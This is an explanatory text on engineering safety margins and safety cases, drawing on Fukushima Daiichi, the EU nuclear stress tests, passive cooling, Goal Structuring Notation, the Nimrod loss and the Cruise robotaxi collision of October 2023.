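The plant had thirteen emergency generators. Three were cooled by air and so did not depend on the seawater pumps. All three appear to have survived the water, but two fed switchgear in a basement, which flooded. The flood that disabled the pumps therefore also cut off power from these two generators, despite their different cooling method. Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6 continued to supply power.

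TEPCO had designed the units to withstand eight hours without any AC power by running on batteries. In Units 1, 2 and 4, the flood disabled the batteries or their connections within 10 to 15 minutes. The operators lost their instruments and had no procedure for losing both AC and battery power.

The earthquake, like the tsunami that followed within an hour, exceeded the plant's design basis. The shaking at Units 1 to 5 was significantly stronger than TEPCO's designers had estimated, but the IAEA found no sign of notable damage to safety equipment and attributes this to conservative seismic design. The plant survived the earthquake because its builders had allowed a large margin for shaking, but they had allowed no comparable margin for flooding.

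### What the European stress tests asked

Two weeks after the accident, the heads of government of the European Union called for "stress tests" of all its nuclear plants. The Belgian nuclear regulator, FANC, published its version of the instructions in May as *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011). Operators had to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". They first assumed the loss of the grid connection, then of the ordinary backup generators, then of any other backup source. They also had to consider losing the river or sea that carries away the reactor's heat, both alone and together with the loss of power.

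For each stage, the operator had to report how long the plant had before fuel damage became unavoidable, where the cliff edges were, and what could be done about them. FANC gives water coming over a dike and batteries running out as examples of cliff edges. The operator also had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours and no portable equipment for 24 hours and, where reasonable, that an event affected every reactor on the site.

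This approach avoids a weakness of the hook calculation, which needs a probability distribution for the load. An operator who assumes the generators have been lost does not need to know how likely a 15-metre wave is. The margin is then a length of time, which the operator can compare with the time needed to connect a spare generator.

*The comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (European Commission, 2012) reported that operators of four reactors in two countries would have less than one hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power, the means of removing heat, or both. National regulators saw no technical reason to close any plant, but practically all plants needed improvements. The Commission estimated that these would cost €10 to 25 billion for the EU's 132 reactors.

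The tests were weaker on the cliff edges of natural hazards. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) found that "very few" of the seventeen national reports assessed them as instructed, possibly because operators had only from June to October 2011 for their analyses. The British regulator ONR (2011) noted that operators had concentrated on showing compliance with the design basis and finding ways to make plants more robust, rather than on calculating detailed margins beyond the design basis.

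There is a good case for the British priorities, because a second source of power helps against floods, storms and earthquakes, while calculating the flood margin precisely helps only with decisions about floods. However, the owner still has to know roughly where the cliff edge is, since a spare generator is useless if the flood that knocks out the main supply also reaches the shed where the generator is kept. The Board therefore asked for mobile equipment that is itself protected against extreme natural hazards. It also recommended common European guidance on assessing margins and cliff edges. In France, the regulator ASNR reported that testing the chosen combination of flood events identified the water levels at which cliff edges appear.

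### Design extension conditions

Before Fukushima, Japanese rules gave operators only limited duties to consider severe accidents beyond the design basis. SSR 2/1, the international design rules introduced in the first section, now requires designers to select a set of *design extension conditions*. These are accidents that are more severe than those in the design basis or involve additional failures. The plant must still withstand them without an unacceptable release of radioactivity. Some do not seriously damage the fuel, such as a loss of grid power in which the backup generators also fail. In others, the core melts and the containment must hold it.

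Designers select the conditions by engineering judgement and analysis. They may use best estimates of how the plant will behave instead of the more pessimistic assumptions customary for the design basis. This widens the design range but leaves the equipment with less in reserve near its new limits. For the hook, the same calculated safety factor of 1.5 gives less protection if the load of 100 is an average than if it is a pessimistic figure.

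Designers can choose the loss of a function, whatever its cause, as an extension condition. Choosing a more severe hazard instead may only move the cliff edge. If a designer had believed the estimate of 6.1 metres and chosen an eight-metre flood as the condition, the wave of 2011 would still have flooded Fukushima Daiichi. A plant that can cool its core without AC power or batteries does not depend on an estimate of the wave. It still needs equipment that works in the remaining conditions, which is one reason engineers are interested in passive cooling.

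### When passive cooling is too weak

A passive cooling system uses gravity, evaporation or the natural circulation of warm and cold water instead of pumps. In a simple water loop, the core heats the water, which rises to a heat exchanger, cools and sinks back. The pressure that drives the flow is

driving pressure = density difference × gravity × height

With a height of ten metres and a density difference of 50 kilograms per cubic metre, this comes to about 4,900 pascals, a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. The reactors at Fukushima ran at around 7 million pascals. A force this small may not overcome a partly blocked pipe or a pocket of gas, though a pump can.

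If the flow is too weak to carry away the heat, the system has suffered a *functional failure*, even though every pipe is intact and every valve is in the right position. A fault tree that contains only component failures will not include it.

Natural circulation does partly correct itself. When the flow slows, each kilogram of water absorbs more heat, becomes lighter and pulls harder. For a loop in which the water does not boil, the heat and friction balance at

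flow ∝ ∛(heat × height / resistance)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling the resistance thus reduces the flow by only about 21 per cent, although the water warms up by 26 per cent more on its way past the core.

Suppose the water normally warms by 40 °C and the core overheats if it warms by more than 60 °C. For the same amount of heat, the warming grows with the cube root of the resistance, so the loop fails if the resistance is more than 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times the estimate. Engineers may know the resistance only roughly, with about a two-thirds chance that it lies between half and twice the estimate. If the plausible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of functional failure is about 4 per cent. If the engineers can narrow the two-thirds range to within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, the probability falls to between 1 and 2 in 10,000. The numbers are invented,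 but they illustrate how strongly the probability of failure can depend on the uncertainty when the loop itself stays the same.

Real systems have many uncertain quantities, including heat losses, water levels and the amount of gas in the pipes. Reliability methods for passive systems deal with them by simulation:

1. The analyst defines success, for example a core temperature below a certain limit for 72 hours.
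2. Each uncertain quantity receives a probability distribution, often from expert judgement because full-size tests are rare.
3. A computer draws a value for every quantity and calculates the temperature with a physical model of the plant.
4. After many such runs, the share that exceeds the limit is the estimated probability of functional failure.
5. The analyst enters this probability into the fault tree as a basic event, beside the valve failures.

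The simulation also compares a load, the calculated temperature, with a capacity, the limit. Under the rule for clean test records, supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand requires 3,000 runs without a failure. Detailed models can be too slow for that, so analysts often fit a simpler formula to fewer runs and sample from the formula. More runs reduce the statistical error, but they don't correct any errors in how the model represents the plant.

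The resistance of a particular loop is largely fixed once it has been built, so a 4 per cent probability that it is too high means there is a 4 per cent chance that the loop fails on nearly all demands, not that it fails on four demands in a hundred. A second loop of the same design gives little protection, because an error in the friction estimate would probably affect both loops, making it a shared cause as described in the previous section. One realistic test of the finished loop could remove most of the doubt.

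Unit 1 at Fukushima had a passive cooling system, the isolation condenser, which failed in a different way. It took steam from the reactor, condensed it in tubes under water and returned the water by gravity. After the earthquake, its two loops cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped them, as their procedures required, to protect the reactor vessel from thermal stress. They then used one loop to control the cooling, and happened to switch it off just before the tsunami arrived.

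When some indicator lamps came back about two and a half hours later, the operators tried to open the outer valves, but the condenser did not start. The IAEA concludes that the valves inside the containment had also closed. These valves ran on AC power and stayed where they were if that power failed, but closed automatically if the battery power for their controls failed first. Whether the cooling loop was open therefore depended on which power supply the water reached first. The driving force had been more than adequate, and an estimate of functional failure would not have revealed the problem.

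### A margin in the wrong quantity

All of these calculations assume that the analyst has chosen the quantity that matters. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, said in *EU Stress Test* (2013) that the country's plants were adequately protected against a flood expected once in 10,000 years, and that the operators had reported margins beyond it. But ENSI left open whether debris could completely block the hydraulic structures. The margin in water flow does not help to answer that question, because a plant may have metres to spare at the expected flow and none if tree trunks dam the river below it.

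The best approach is to start by assuming that a vital function has been lost, as the stress tests did. An operator who assumes that cooling water is unavailable does not need to know whether debris, ice or an earthquake cut it off. This leaves far fewer cases to consider, because a reactor has many possible hazards but only a few vital functions.

The method still relies on whatever equipment the operator assumes will work. FANC let operators assume that steam-driven pumps would run if they did not depend on the lost power and their designers had allowed for the initiating event. This assumption applies premise 2 again, now to the next component. The cause can matter here too, since a flood, unlike a storm, may leave mud in a pump room.

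### Capacity that changes

In the hook example, capacity varied between hooks but did not change over time, whereas real equipment weakens with age. If corrosion lowers the average capacity from 150 to 130 kilograms and the standard deviations of load and capacity both stay at 10 kilograms, the probability of failure rises from 0.02 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the stress tests left out ageing and design faults. With ageing left out, an operator could report a design margin that the plant no longer had.

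The Peer Review Board's findings partly answer this objection. Operators and regulators checked the plants against their licences, and the Board saw no indication that any plant failed to comply, apart from minor deviations. It also recommended that regulators reassess natural hazards and the plants' protection against them at least every ten years. Regular inspection is a reasonable way to deal with slow changes, but it depends on measuring the actual condition of the equipment, because a plant can comply with a licence that is based on outdated figures.

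Inspection does not help when the accident itself reduces the capacity. At Macondo, the buckled pipe left the shear ram unable to close. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami it caused then disabled all but one of the emergency generators or their power connections. For such cases, the calculation needs a correlation ρ between capacity and load:

standard deviation of margin = √(σ_C² + σ_L² − 2 × ρ × σ_C × σ_L)

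Here σ_C and σ_L are the standard deviations of capacity and load. If capacity tends to fall when load rises, ρ is negative and the margin becomes more uncertain. With a ρ of −0.5, the original hook's probability of failure is about 2 in 1,000 instead of 2 in 10,000. An analyst who knows of the connection can easily include it, but a single correlation describes a gradual tendency. If the capacity drops to zero at a certain load, as it does when water reaches the switchgear, the analyst has to model that threshold explicitly.

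### Extrapolating beyond the record

The probability of 2 in 10,000 also depends on the bell curve continuing far beyond the data. An engineer who has tested a hundred hooks can estimate the average and the standard deviation fairly well, but has probably never seen one that was three and a half standard deviations too weak. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, an average margin of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1 guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most

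14.1² / (14.1² + 50²) ≈ 7.4 per cent

Most real distributions are much less extreme than this worst case, but the difference between 7.4 per cent and 0.02 per cent comes entirely from the assumed shape.

The problem is larger for natural hazards. Nuclear Engineering International reports that almost all countries in the stress tests required the design basis to cover at least a flood with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per year. A hundred years of records have only a 1 per cent chance of containing such a flood, so engineers have to extrapolate its height. The EU's reactors stood on 58 sites. If a flood exceeded the design level at each site once in 10,000 years, independently of the other sites, this would happen at one of them about every 170 years.

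France limited its statistical extrapolation to floods with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, and added a margin or a conventional combination of events. This shows more clearly how far the statistics can be relied on. But the added margin is a judgement, and nobody can say precisely what probability it corresponds to.

One argument for extrapolation is that physical models can draw on more than the local record. The trial calculation of around 15 metres for Fukushima, for example, was based on what the offshore fault might do as well as what people had observed there. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964 had already shown what similar faults could produce. The IAEA criticises the plant's original assessment for not using such comparisons.

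The agreement with the actual wave is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the calculation assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake and the actual one was magnitude 9.0. At the time, no one had a reliable way to choose between the estimates of 6.1 and 15 metres. TEPCO treated the disagreement as a reason for further study. In a margin analysis, it would have counted as an uncertainty of about nine metres, far larger than the seawalls' margin. TEPCO could have prepared for the higher estimate while experts were still reviewing the models, for example by protecting the generators and their switchgear from water.

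## How safety cases record and challenge their assumptions

TEPCO had two estimates of the tsunami that could hit Fukushima Daiichi. The plant could roughly cope with the smaller tsunami, but the larger one would flood it. Anyone who called the plant safe in 2010 was assuming that the lower estimate was right. A safety case is supposed to record such assumptions so that other people can find and challenge them.

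### An example case for a relief valve

Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. A GSN diagram has the overall claim at the top, more detailed claims below it and references to evidence at the bottom. This table shows the six kinds of entry for an invented relief valve on a chemical reactor vessel:

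| Entry | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | G1: The vessel is acceptably safe from bursting. G2: The pressure passes the set pressure at most once in ten years. G3: The valve fails on at most one demand in a thousand. |
| Strategy | Explains how lower goals support a higher one | Multiply the demand frequency in G2 by the failure probability in G3 |
| Solution | Refers to evidence | For G2, the plant's pressure records. For G3, 3,000 bench tests of this type of valve without a failure. |
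| Context | Defines terms and limits the scope | "Acceptably safe" means less than one burst in 5,000 years |
| Assumption | States something without supporting it | A1: Every demand is within the valve's design range |
| Justification | Explains why the author chose a goal or strategy | The company's safety standard allows this calculation |

G2 and G3 together give one burst in 10,000 years, half the permitted rate. Both have supporting evidence. A1 has none, which GSN allows because it defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In SCSC's formal model of the notation, an assumption is a claim with the status "assumed".

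Adelard, a British safety consultancy, explains that an assumption can mark something uncertain or something another party has to deal with. The engineer who writes the valve's safety case may expect the plant's chemists to work out which reactions can occur in the vessel. If the chemists expect the engineer to have chosen a valve that can handle every possible reaction, nobody checks A1.

An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument below that strategy, and the author does not have to repeat it there. A reviewer who goes straight to G3 therefore sees a claim with 3,000 clean tests and no reminder that the case also depends on assumption A1.

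### Where "works as specified" belongs

G3 is the claim that the valve works as specified. The bench tests are below it in the case, and it supports G1 only in combination with G2 and A1.

*Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, separates these elements more clearly for a computer system that protects a nuclear plant. It divides the claim that the system guarantees a safe condition into two claims, that the specification is adequate to guarantee that condition and that the software implements the specification correctly. Each claim needs its own evidence, which for the first could include checking the specification against a model of the plant. In the valve's case, the author has replaced the first claim with an assumption.

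Suppose A1 is false because a runaway reaction can produce more gas than the valve can pass. G2, G3 and their evidence remain true, but they no longer establish G1. G1 could still be true if the vessel is stronger than its rating or runaway reactions are extremely rare. But if one demand in a hundred is a runaway reaction that bursts the vessel, the first section's formula gives a burst about once in 900 years, and G1 is false.

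The author could avoid A1 by limiting the scope in the context, so that G1 covers only demands inside the design range. G1 would then remain true even if a runaway reaction burst the vessel. The narrower scope is acceptable only if another part of the plant's safety case covers runaway reactions, because the people working next to the vessel need to know whether it will burst, whatever the cause.

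When the evidence falls short of a claim, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises the author to weaken the claim, then revise every higher claim that depends on it. For example, if the bench tests used only cold air, the author has to restrict both G3 and G1 to similar demands or find more evidence.

### How a doubt enters the case

A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. The 2021 version of GSN added a way to draw one. A dashed arrow connects the defeater to the part of the case it challenges, and a cross marks that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds.

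*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A *rebuttal* is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a report that an identical vessel burst although its valve had opened. An *undercutting* challenge attacks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. The possibility of a runaway reaction undercuts the valve's case because it removes the good reason to believe G1 without proving that G1 is false.

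Reviewers can easily challenge the wrong part of a safety case. SCSC's group cautions against attacking valid evidence when the fault lies in what the author infers from it. If a reviewer marks the bench tests as defeated, the owner may repeat them, which would not resolve the doubt about runaway reactions.

### Assurance 2.0

In most safety cases, the lower claims make the upper claim probable without proving it. Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method, *Assurance 2.0*, in which the lower claims should logically entail the upper one. Anyone using the method has to flag any step that falls short of entailment and take special care with it.

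To close the logical gap, the author usually needs a *side-claim* stating the condition under which the step is valid. For the valve, it could be "The vessel bursts only if the valve fails on a demand of the kind covered by G3." This serves the same purpose as A1, but the author now has to support it or openly mark it as an assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence is from what it means. "The valves opened in 3,000 bench tests" is what they call a measured claim, while G3 is the useful claim that the author derives from it. One of the measures they suggest for the strength of this support is

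log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose a healthy valve passes the bench test 99 per cent of the time and a stuck one 1 per cent of the time. A pass then gives a likelihood ratio of 99 for the claim that the valve is healthy. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is about 2, which is strong support. But a valve that is too small for a runaway reaction opens on the bench as readily as a large one, so the ratio for the claim that the valve is large enough is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The test provides no support for that claim, however often the engineer repeats it.

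In Assurance 2.0, a defeater has its own argument and evidence. It may be *exact*, meaning that it directly negates a claim, or *exploratory*, meaning that it raises a doubt for someone to look into. An exploratory defeater for the valve's case might read: "If the cooling fails, a runaway reaction can produce more gas than the valve can pass." To investigate it, a chemist could heat a small sample in a sealed container and measure the gas, while an engineer estimates how often the cooling fails. The outcome depends on what they find:

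| Finding | Outcome | Vessel bursts about once in |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals cannot run away | The author refutes the defeater and can keep it as commentary | 10,000 years |
| A runaway reaction bursts the vessel once in 100,000 years | The owner accepts it as a residual risk | 9,100 years |
| A runaway reaction bursts the vessel once in 1,000 years | The defeater stands, so the owner has to change the plant or give up G1 | 900 years |

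The owner can accept the residual risk in the second row only because the original calculation was better than the target of 5,000 years. If the target had been 10,000 years, even this small addition to the risk would have meant missing it.

A case is complete when its author has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk, and only negligible residual risks remain. Bloomfield and Rushby also require it to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. People have to apply this demanding standard with the knowledge they have, which at Macondo did not include the effect of pressure inside the drill pipe.

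*Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) addresses this limitation with a separate claim about unanticipated failures. Nobody can investigate an unknown failure directly, so the support for this claim is indirect: conservative design, proven equipment, diversity and several layers of defence. Including the claim makes it clear that the list of failures is incomplete, but nobody can say how much protection these measures provide.

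Gao and colleagues also describe how a reasonable shortcut can hide an assumption. Analysts often study only the worst event of a given type and assume that it covers the milder ones. For Three Mile Island, analysts had assumed that a large leak of cooling water would be worse than a small one, but the opposite turned out to be true.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined at length in his official review of the accident, published in 2009.

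Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins quotes him, and found that it "missed the key dangers". The most important of these was that escaping fuel could reach a very hot air duct and ignite. He concluded that preparing the case with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

According to the review, the people who were supposed to find out whether the Nimrod was safe widely assumed that it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Thirty years without a fire of this kind is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because by the rule for clean test records it is compatible with one such fire in the fleet about every ten years. The air-to-air refuelling system was added later, so part of the record did not cover it.

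In GSN, a goal may not support itself, directly or through other goals. This prevents circular arguments in the diagram, but the problem with the Nimrod safety case was in its authors' thinking. Someone who already believes the conclusion can select favourable evidence and still draw a diagram that follows every rule.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and proportionate to the risk. He wanted them to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". He also found that safety cases had a clearly defined purpose but that people had little practical guidance on how to build one.

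### Leveson's criticism

Haddon-Cave believed that a well-prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, who had tested the independence of program failures with John Knight, is more sceptical of the approach itself. Hawkins summarises her criticism in three points:

- Safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion and ignore evidence against it, because their authors start by presuming that the system is safe.
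- Companies often write the case after they have finished the design, when it can no longer influence the design and there is pressure to show that the system is safe.
- Companies may treat the case as paperwork that they have to produce, so it plays no part in making the system safer.

Gao and colleagues point to a further source of bias. Safety case authors usually start with the top claim and divide it into smaller claims, although the logic runs from the evidence upwards. They have therefore already decided what a test report needs to show by the time they examine it.

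A safety case only documents an argument, as defenders can reply, and readers have to judge it for themselves. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says explicitly that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. This caveat does not help readers who see only the evidence that the author chose to look for.

Work on a safety case should include looking for evidence against it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for British military projects, asks project teams to try to refute their safety cases throughout a system's life. It also accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion, which matters because people are unlikely to look hard for a result they are not allowed to report.

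Gao and colleagues go further and let the assessor write a second safety case. In their example, which concerns a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, the assessor's top claim is that the system's interactions with its environment will not degrade its ability to shut down the reactor. They say the company applying for approval would never choose this as its top claim, so the assessor cannot simply follow the company's reasoning.

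### York's method of challenging each step

Hawkins, who works at the University of York, takes the three criticisms seriously but thinks that a better process will help more than new notations or software. His method has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the argument about the system's risks.
2. Look for significant challenges to it.
3. Decide how to answer each challenge.
4. Carry out those answers, then return to stage 1 for the next level.
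5. Have people who did not write the case review it.
6. Monitor and update the case while the system is in use.

The main change is in stages 2 to 4, where the author has to stop after each level and ask how it might be wrong, while designers can still change the system. The author can answer a challenge by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for more confidence in a doubtful element, adding an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitoring for the problem once the system is in use.

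Hawkins demonstrates this on an invented case for a pump that delivers insulin to patients. The first version claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because the manufacturer has dealt with three known hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. He then raises five challenges:

| Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory | An argument about who wrote the document and how others checked it |
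| Someone may modify the pump | Rebuttal: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | A manual, training and independent audits |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | An argument about how analysts compiled the list, and a system for reporting new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not on the list | A new entry on the list and a new claim in the argument |

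Unplanned use is an off-design condition, and the response to it relies partly on audit reports and training records that will not exist until hospitals are using the pump. A regulator who approves the pump beforehand has to trust that these records will turn out well. The rebuttal about modifications is also weaker than it looks, since the tests can cover only the kinds of tampering that the testers thought of.

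The challenge that added a hazard to the argument was about allergic reactions and came from experience with earlier pumps. This is a good reason to give challengers access to incident reports, since they might never have thought of the hazard from reading the diagram alone.

An invented example cannot show that the method finds more hazards than ordinary practice, and Hawkins says the method still needs trials on more complex systems and assessment by independent developers. Leveson's criticism therefore still has some force. Authors who list challenges to their own work may favour the ones they can answer, so someone who has nothing to lose from a negative result should look for defeaters too. But if safety cases were abolished, the owner of the relief valve would still be relying on A1, and a reviewer would have a harder time finding that assumption.

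### The chance that the whole argument is unsound

Even a careful review can miss a flaw. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed including this possibility in the risk estimate:

risk = P(argument is sound) × risk if sound + P(argument is unsound) × risk if unsound

Suppose a safety case claims an accident risk of one in a million per year. There is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

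0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Reducing the claimed risk to zero would lower the total only to 1 in 100,000. A check that reduced the chance of an unsound argument to 0.1 per cent would lower it to about 2 in a million.

The formula looks like the first section's formula for off-design demands, but the 1 per cent means something different. If 1 per cent of demands are off-design, a long enough record will contain ordinary and off-design demands in roughly that proportion. In this formula, the 1 per cent expresses the analyst's uncertainty about whether the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound from the start, for every demand and every plant that relies on it.

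This becomes important after an accident. If the risk comes from a known share of unusual demands, an accident is bad luck, and the estimate for the next year remains 1.1 in 100,000. If it comes from doubt about the argument, the accident is evidence against the argument. The probability that the argument is unsound rises from 1 per cent to

(0.01 × 0.001) / 0.000011 ≈ 91 per cent

and the estimated risk for the next year rises to about 9 in 10,000. An owner with several such plants would then have to worry about all of them. A good record changes the estimate much less, since a hundred years without an accident would lower the probability of an unsound argument only from 1 to about 0.9 per cent.

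The 1 per cent and the one in a thousand are judgements that nobody can measure, and an analyst can get almost any total by choosing them freely. But leaving them out amounts to assuming that the argument cannot be wrong. In the example, the claim of one in a million is roughly right only if the chance of an unsound argument is well below one in a thousand. This is hard to believe of most safety cases, and harder still of General Electric's claim that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail less than once in 400 trillion demands.

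The formula is most useful as a limit on what a safety case can claim, and it does not replace the search for defeaters. If someone identifies a specific doubt, such as the possibility of a runaway reaction, the analyst should investigate it and include it in the main calculation, leaving the second term for flaws that nobody has found.

### Keeping assumptions true in service

The owner of the relief valve can sometimes make A1 true by changing how people use the vessel. If the valve can handle a runaway reaction in 200 kilograms of chemicals but not in 300, the owner can limit each batch to 200 kilograms. That limit becomes a caveat in the safety case, a condition that the operators must respect for the claim to hold.

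Projects may add caveats because they reach a deadline with evidence still missing. ASEMS tells them to consider how the people concerned will learn of each caveat, how to enforce it, whether it creates new hazards and whether caveats might interact. For the vessel, a notice on the wall works only if everyone reads and remembers it. A feed tank that holds only 200 kilograms is a better safeguard, although someone could still fill it twice. Smaller batches also require workers to open and refill the vessel more often, which may expose them to fumes.

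Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more general version of this approach, in which engineers define a safe region of operation and add a separate guard to keep the system within it. Nuclear plants do this with limits on pressure, temperature and flow, which are easier to monitor than the detailed state of the reactor core. On the chemical vessel, a guard could stop the feed when the temperature reaches a set value. The guard is also a protective component, so premises 1 to 4 apply to it, but its task may be simple enough for engineers to test it thoroughly.

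An owner who cannot enforce an assumption can monitor it instead. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) proposes "safety contracts" that record the limits on which a safety case depends, so that engineers can compare those limits with data from the working system. Suppose a company has fifty vessels like the one in the example. If G2 is true of all of them, their valves should face no more than about five demands a year in total. Twelve or more demands would then occur by chance in only about one year in 180, so such a year would be a good reason to reopen the case.

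The same method works poorly for A1. If each vessel has a runaway reaction once in 1,000 years, the fifty vessels together have one every twenty years on average, and the first sign of trouble may be a burst vessel. The company can learn more from events that precede a runaway reaction, such as cooling failures and unexpected rises in temperature, because they happen more often and usually do no harm. But it can do this only if someone has already thought of runaway reactions.

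Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. ASEMS says that when new evidence undermines an accepted argument, the project should question the whole safety case and, if the problem is serious enough, take the system out of service. It also lists changes that call for a revision, including new activities, a different operating environment and use beyond the original design intent or design life.

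Operators can notice such a change only if they know what the case assumes. ASEMS suggests keeping the assumptions in a separate document that experts can review long before the safety case report is ready. A plant manager who wants to increase the batch size could then look up A1 and see that G1 depends on it.

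## Protective functions in automated vehicles and other machine-learning systems

The owner of the relief valve can limit each batch to 200 kilograms because batches can be weighed. Such limits are much harder to write for software that learned its task from examples. Engineers can specify that an automated car must recognise pedestrians, but they cannot write down every arrangement of pixels that shows one. They instead train the software on labelled images, and its behaviour depends on what those images contain. The tested range has no clear boundary because a new image can differ from all earlier ones in ways nobody thought to measure.

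### The operational design domain

The closest counterpart to a design range is the *operational design domain*. The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function", where "designed", according to a note, means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, surroundings and the vehicle itself, including its speed and what its sensors can perceive. For example, a company might let its cars drive themselves on certain city streets at up to 30 mph, except in fog.

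The level of automation determines what must happen at the edge of the domain. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the level of robotaxis, the system itself must bring the car to a safe state. Level 5 has no domain limits, so strictly speaking no condition is off-design.

An operational design domain applies to the whole driving system, whose components each have their own design range. A car can therefore be inside its domain while one of its components faces a condition that nobody specified. Domains also describe settings better than events. For example, "city streets at night" includes a night when another car knocks a pedestrian into the lane.

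### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262, the earlier standard for car makers, covers random hardware failures and faults in design or software. It assumes that the car is safe if everything works as intended. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is false. It calls their causes *functional insufficiencies* and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a flaw in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of the technology, such as a sensor range that is too short.

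An insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition* activates it. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. With a collision added at the end, the chain has four steps:

1. A particular sign comes into view (triggering condition).
2. The image recognition cannot tell it from a vehicle (performance insufficiency).
3. The car brakes hard on a clear highway (hazardous behaviour).
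4. The driver behind cannot stop in time (harm).

These insufficiencies involve no broken part, like the functional failure of a passive cooling loop. ISO acknowledges that they could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures.

The standard requires manufacturers to look for possible triggering conditions and, where the risk is too high, to change the function, restrict its use or hand control to someone else. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. ISO gives an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour as one example of a target. By the rule for clean test records, a manufacturer needs three million clean hours in realistic conditions to claim at most one hazardous event in a million hours. A scenario that occurs once in ten million hours has a 74 per cent chance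 of not appearing in a run of that length. The run can therefore put an upper limit on the combined risk from unknown scenarios without revealing what they are.

ISO also describes harm that requires two insufficiencies at once. For example, a driver-assistance system steers wrongly, and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect that the driver is not paying attention. Unrelated triggering conditions will seldom coincide, but if low sun dazzles both the road camera and the driver camera, both insufficiencies are triggered together and premise 4 is false.

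### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian was crossing against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise (2024) later published an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which gives this sequence:

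| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands, at about 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
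| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car's movement after the first stop was a protective manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), one subsystem detects collisions and selects a response that should minimise safety risks and disruption. The car often pulls over out of traffic, but sometimes it stays where it is. Pulling over is meant to achieve a *minimal risk condition*, a state that reduces risk when a vehicle cannot complete its trip. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

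Exponent traced the wrong choice to how the software located the impact. The software used the positions of objects it had tracked just before the collision with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At that moment the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and pulled the vehicle over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

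A second error, in the digital map, contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over is supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

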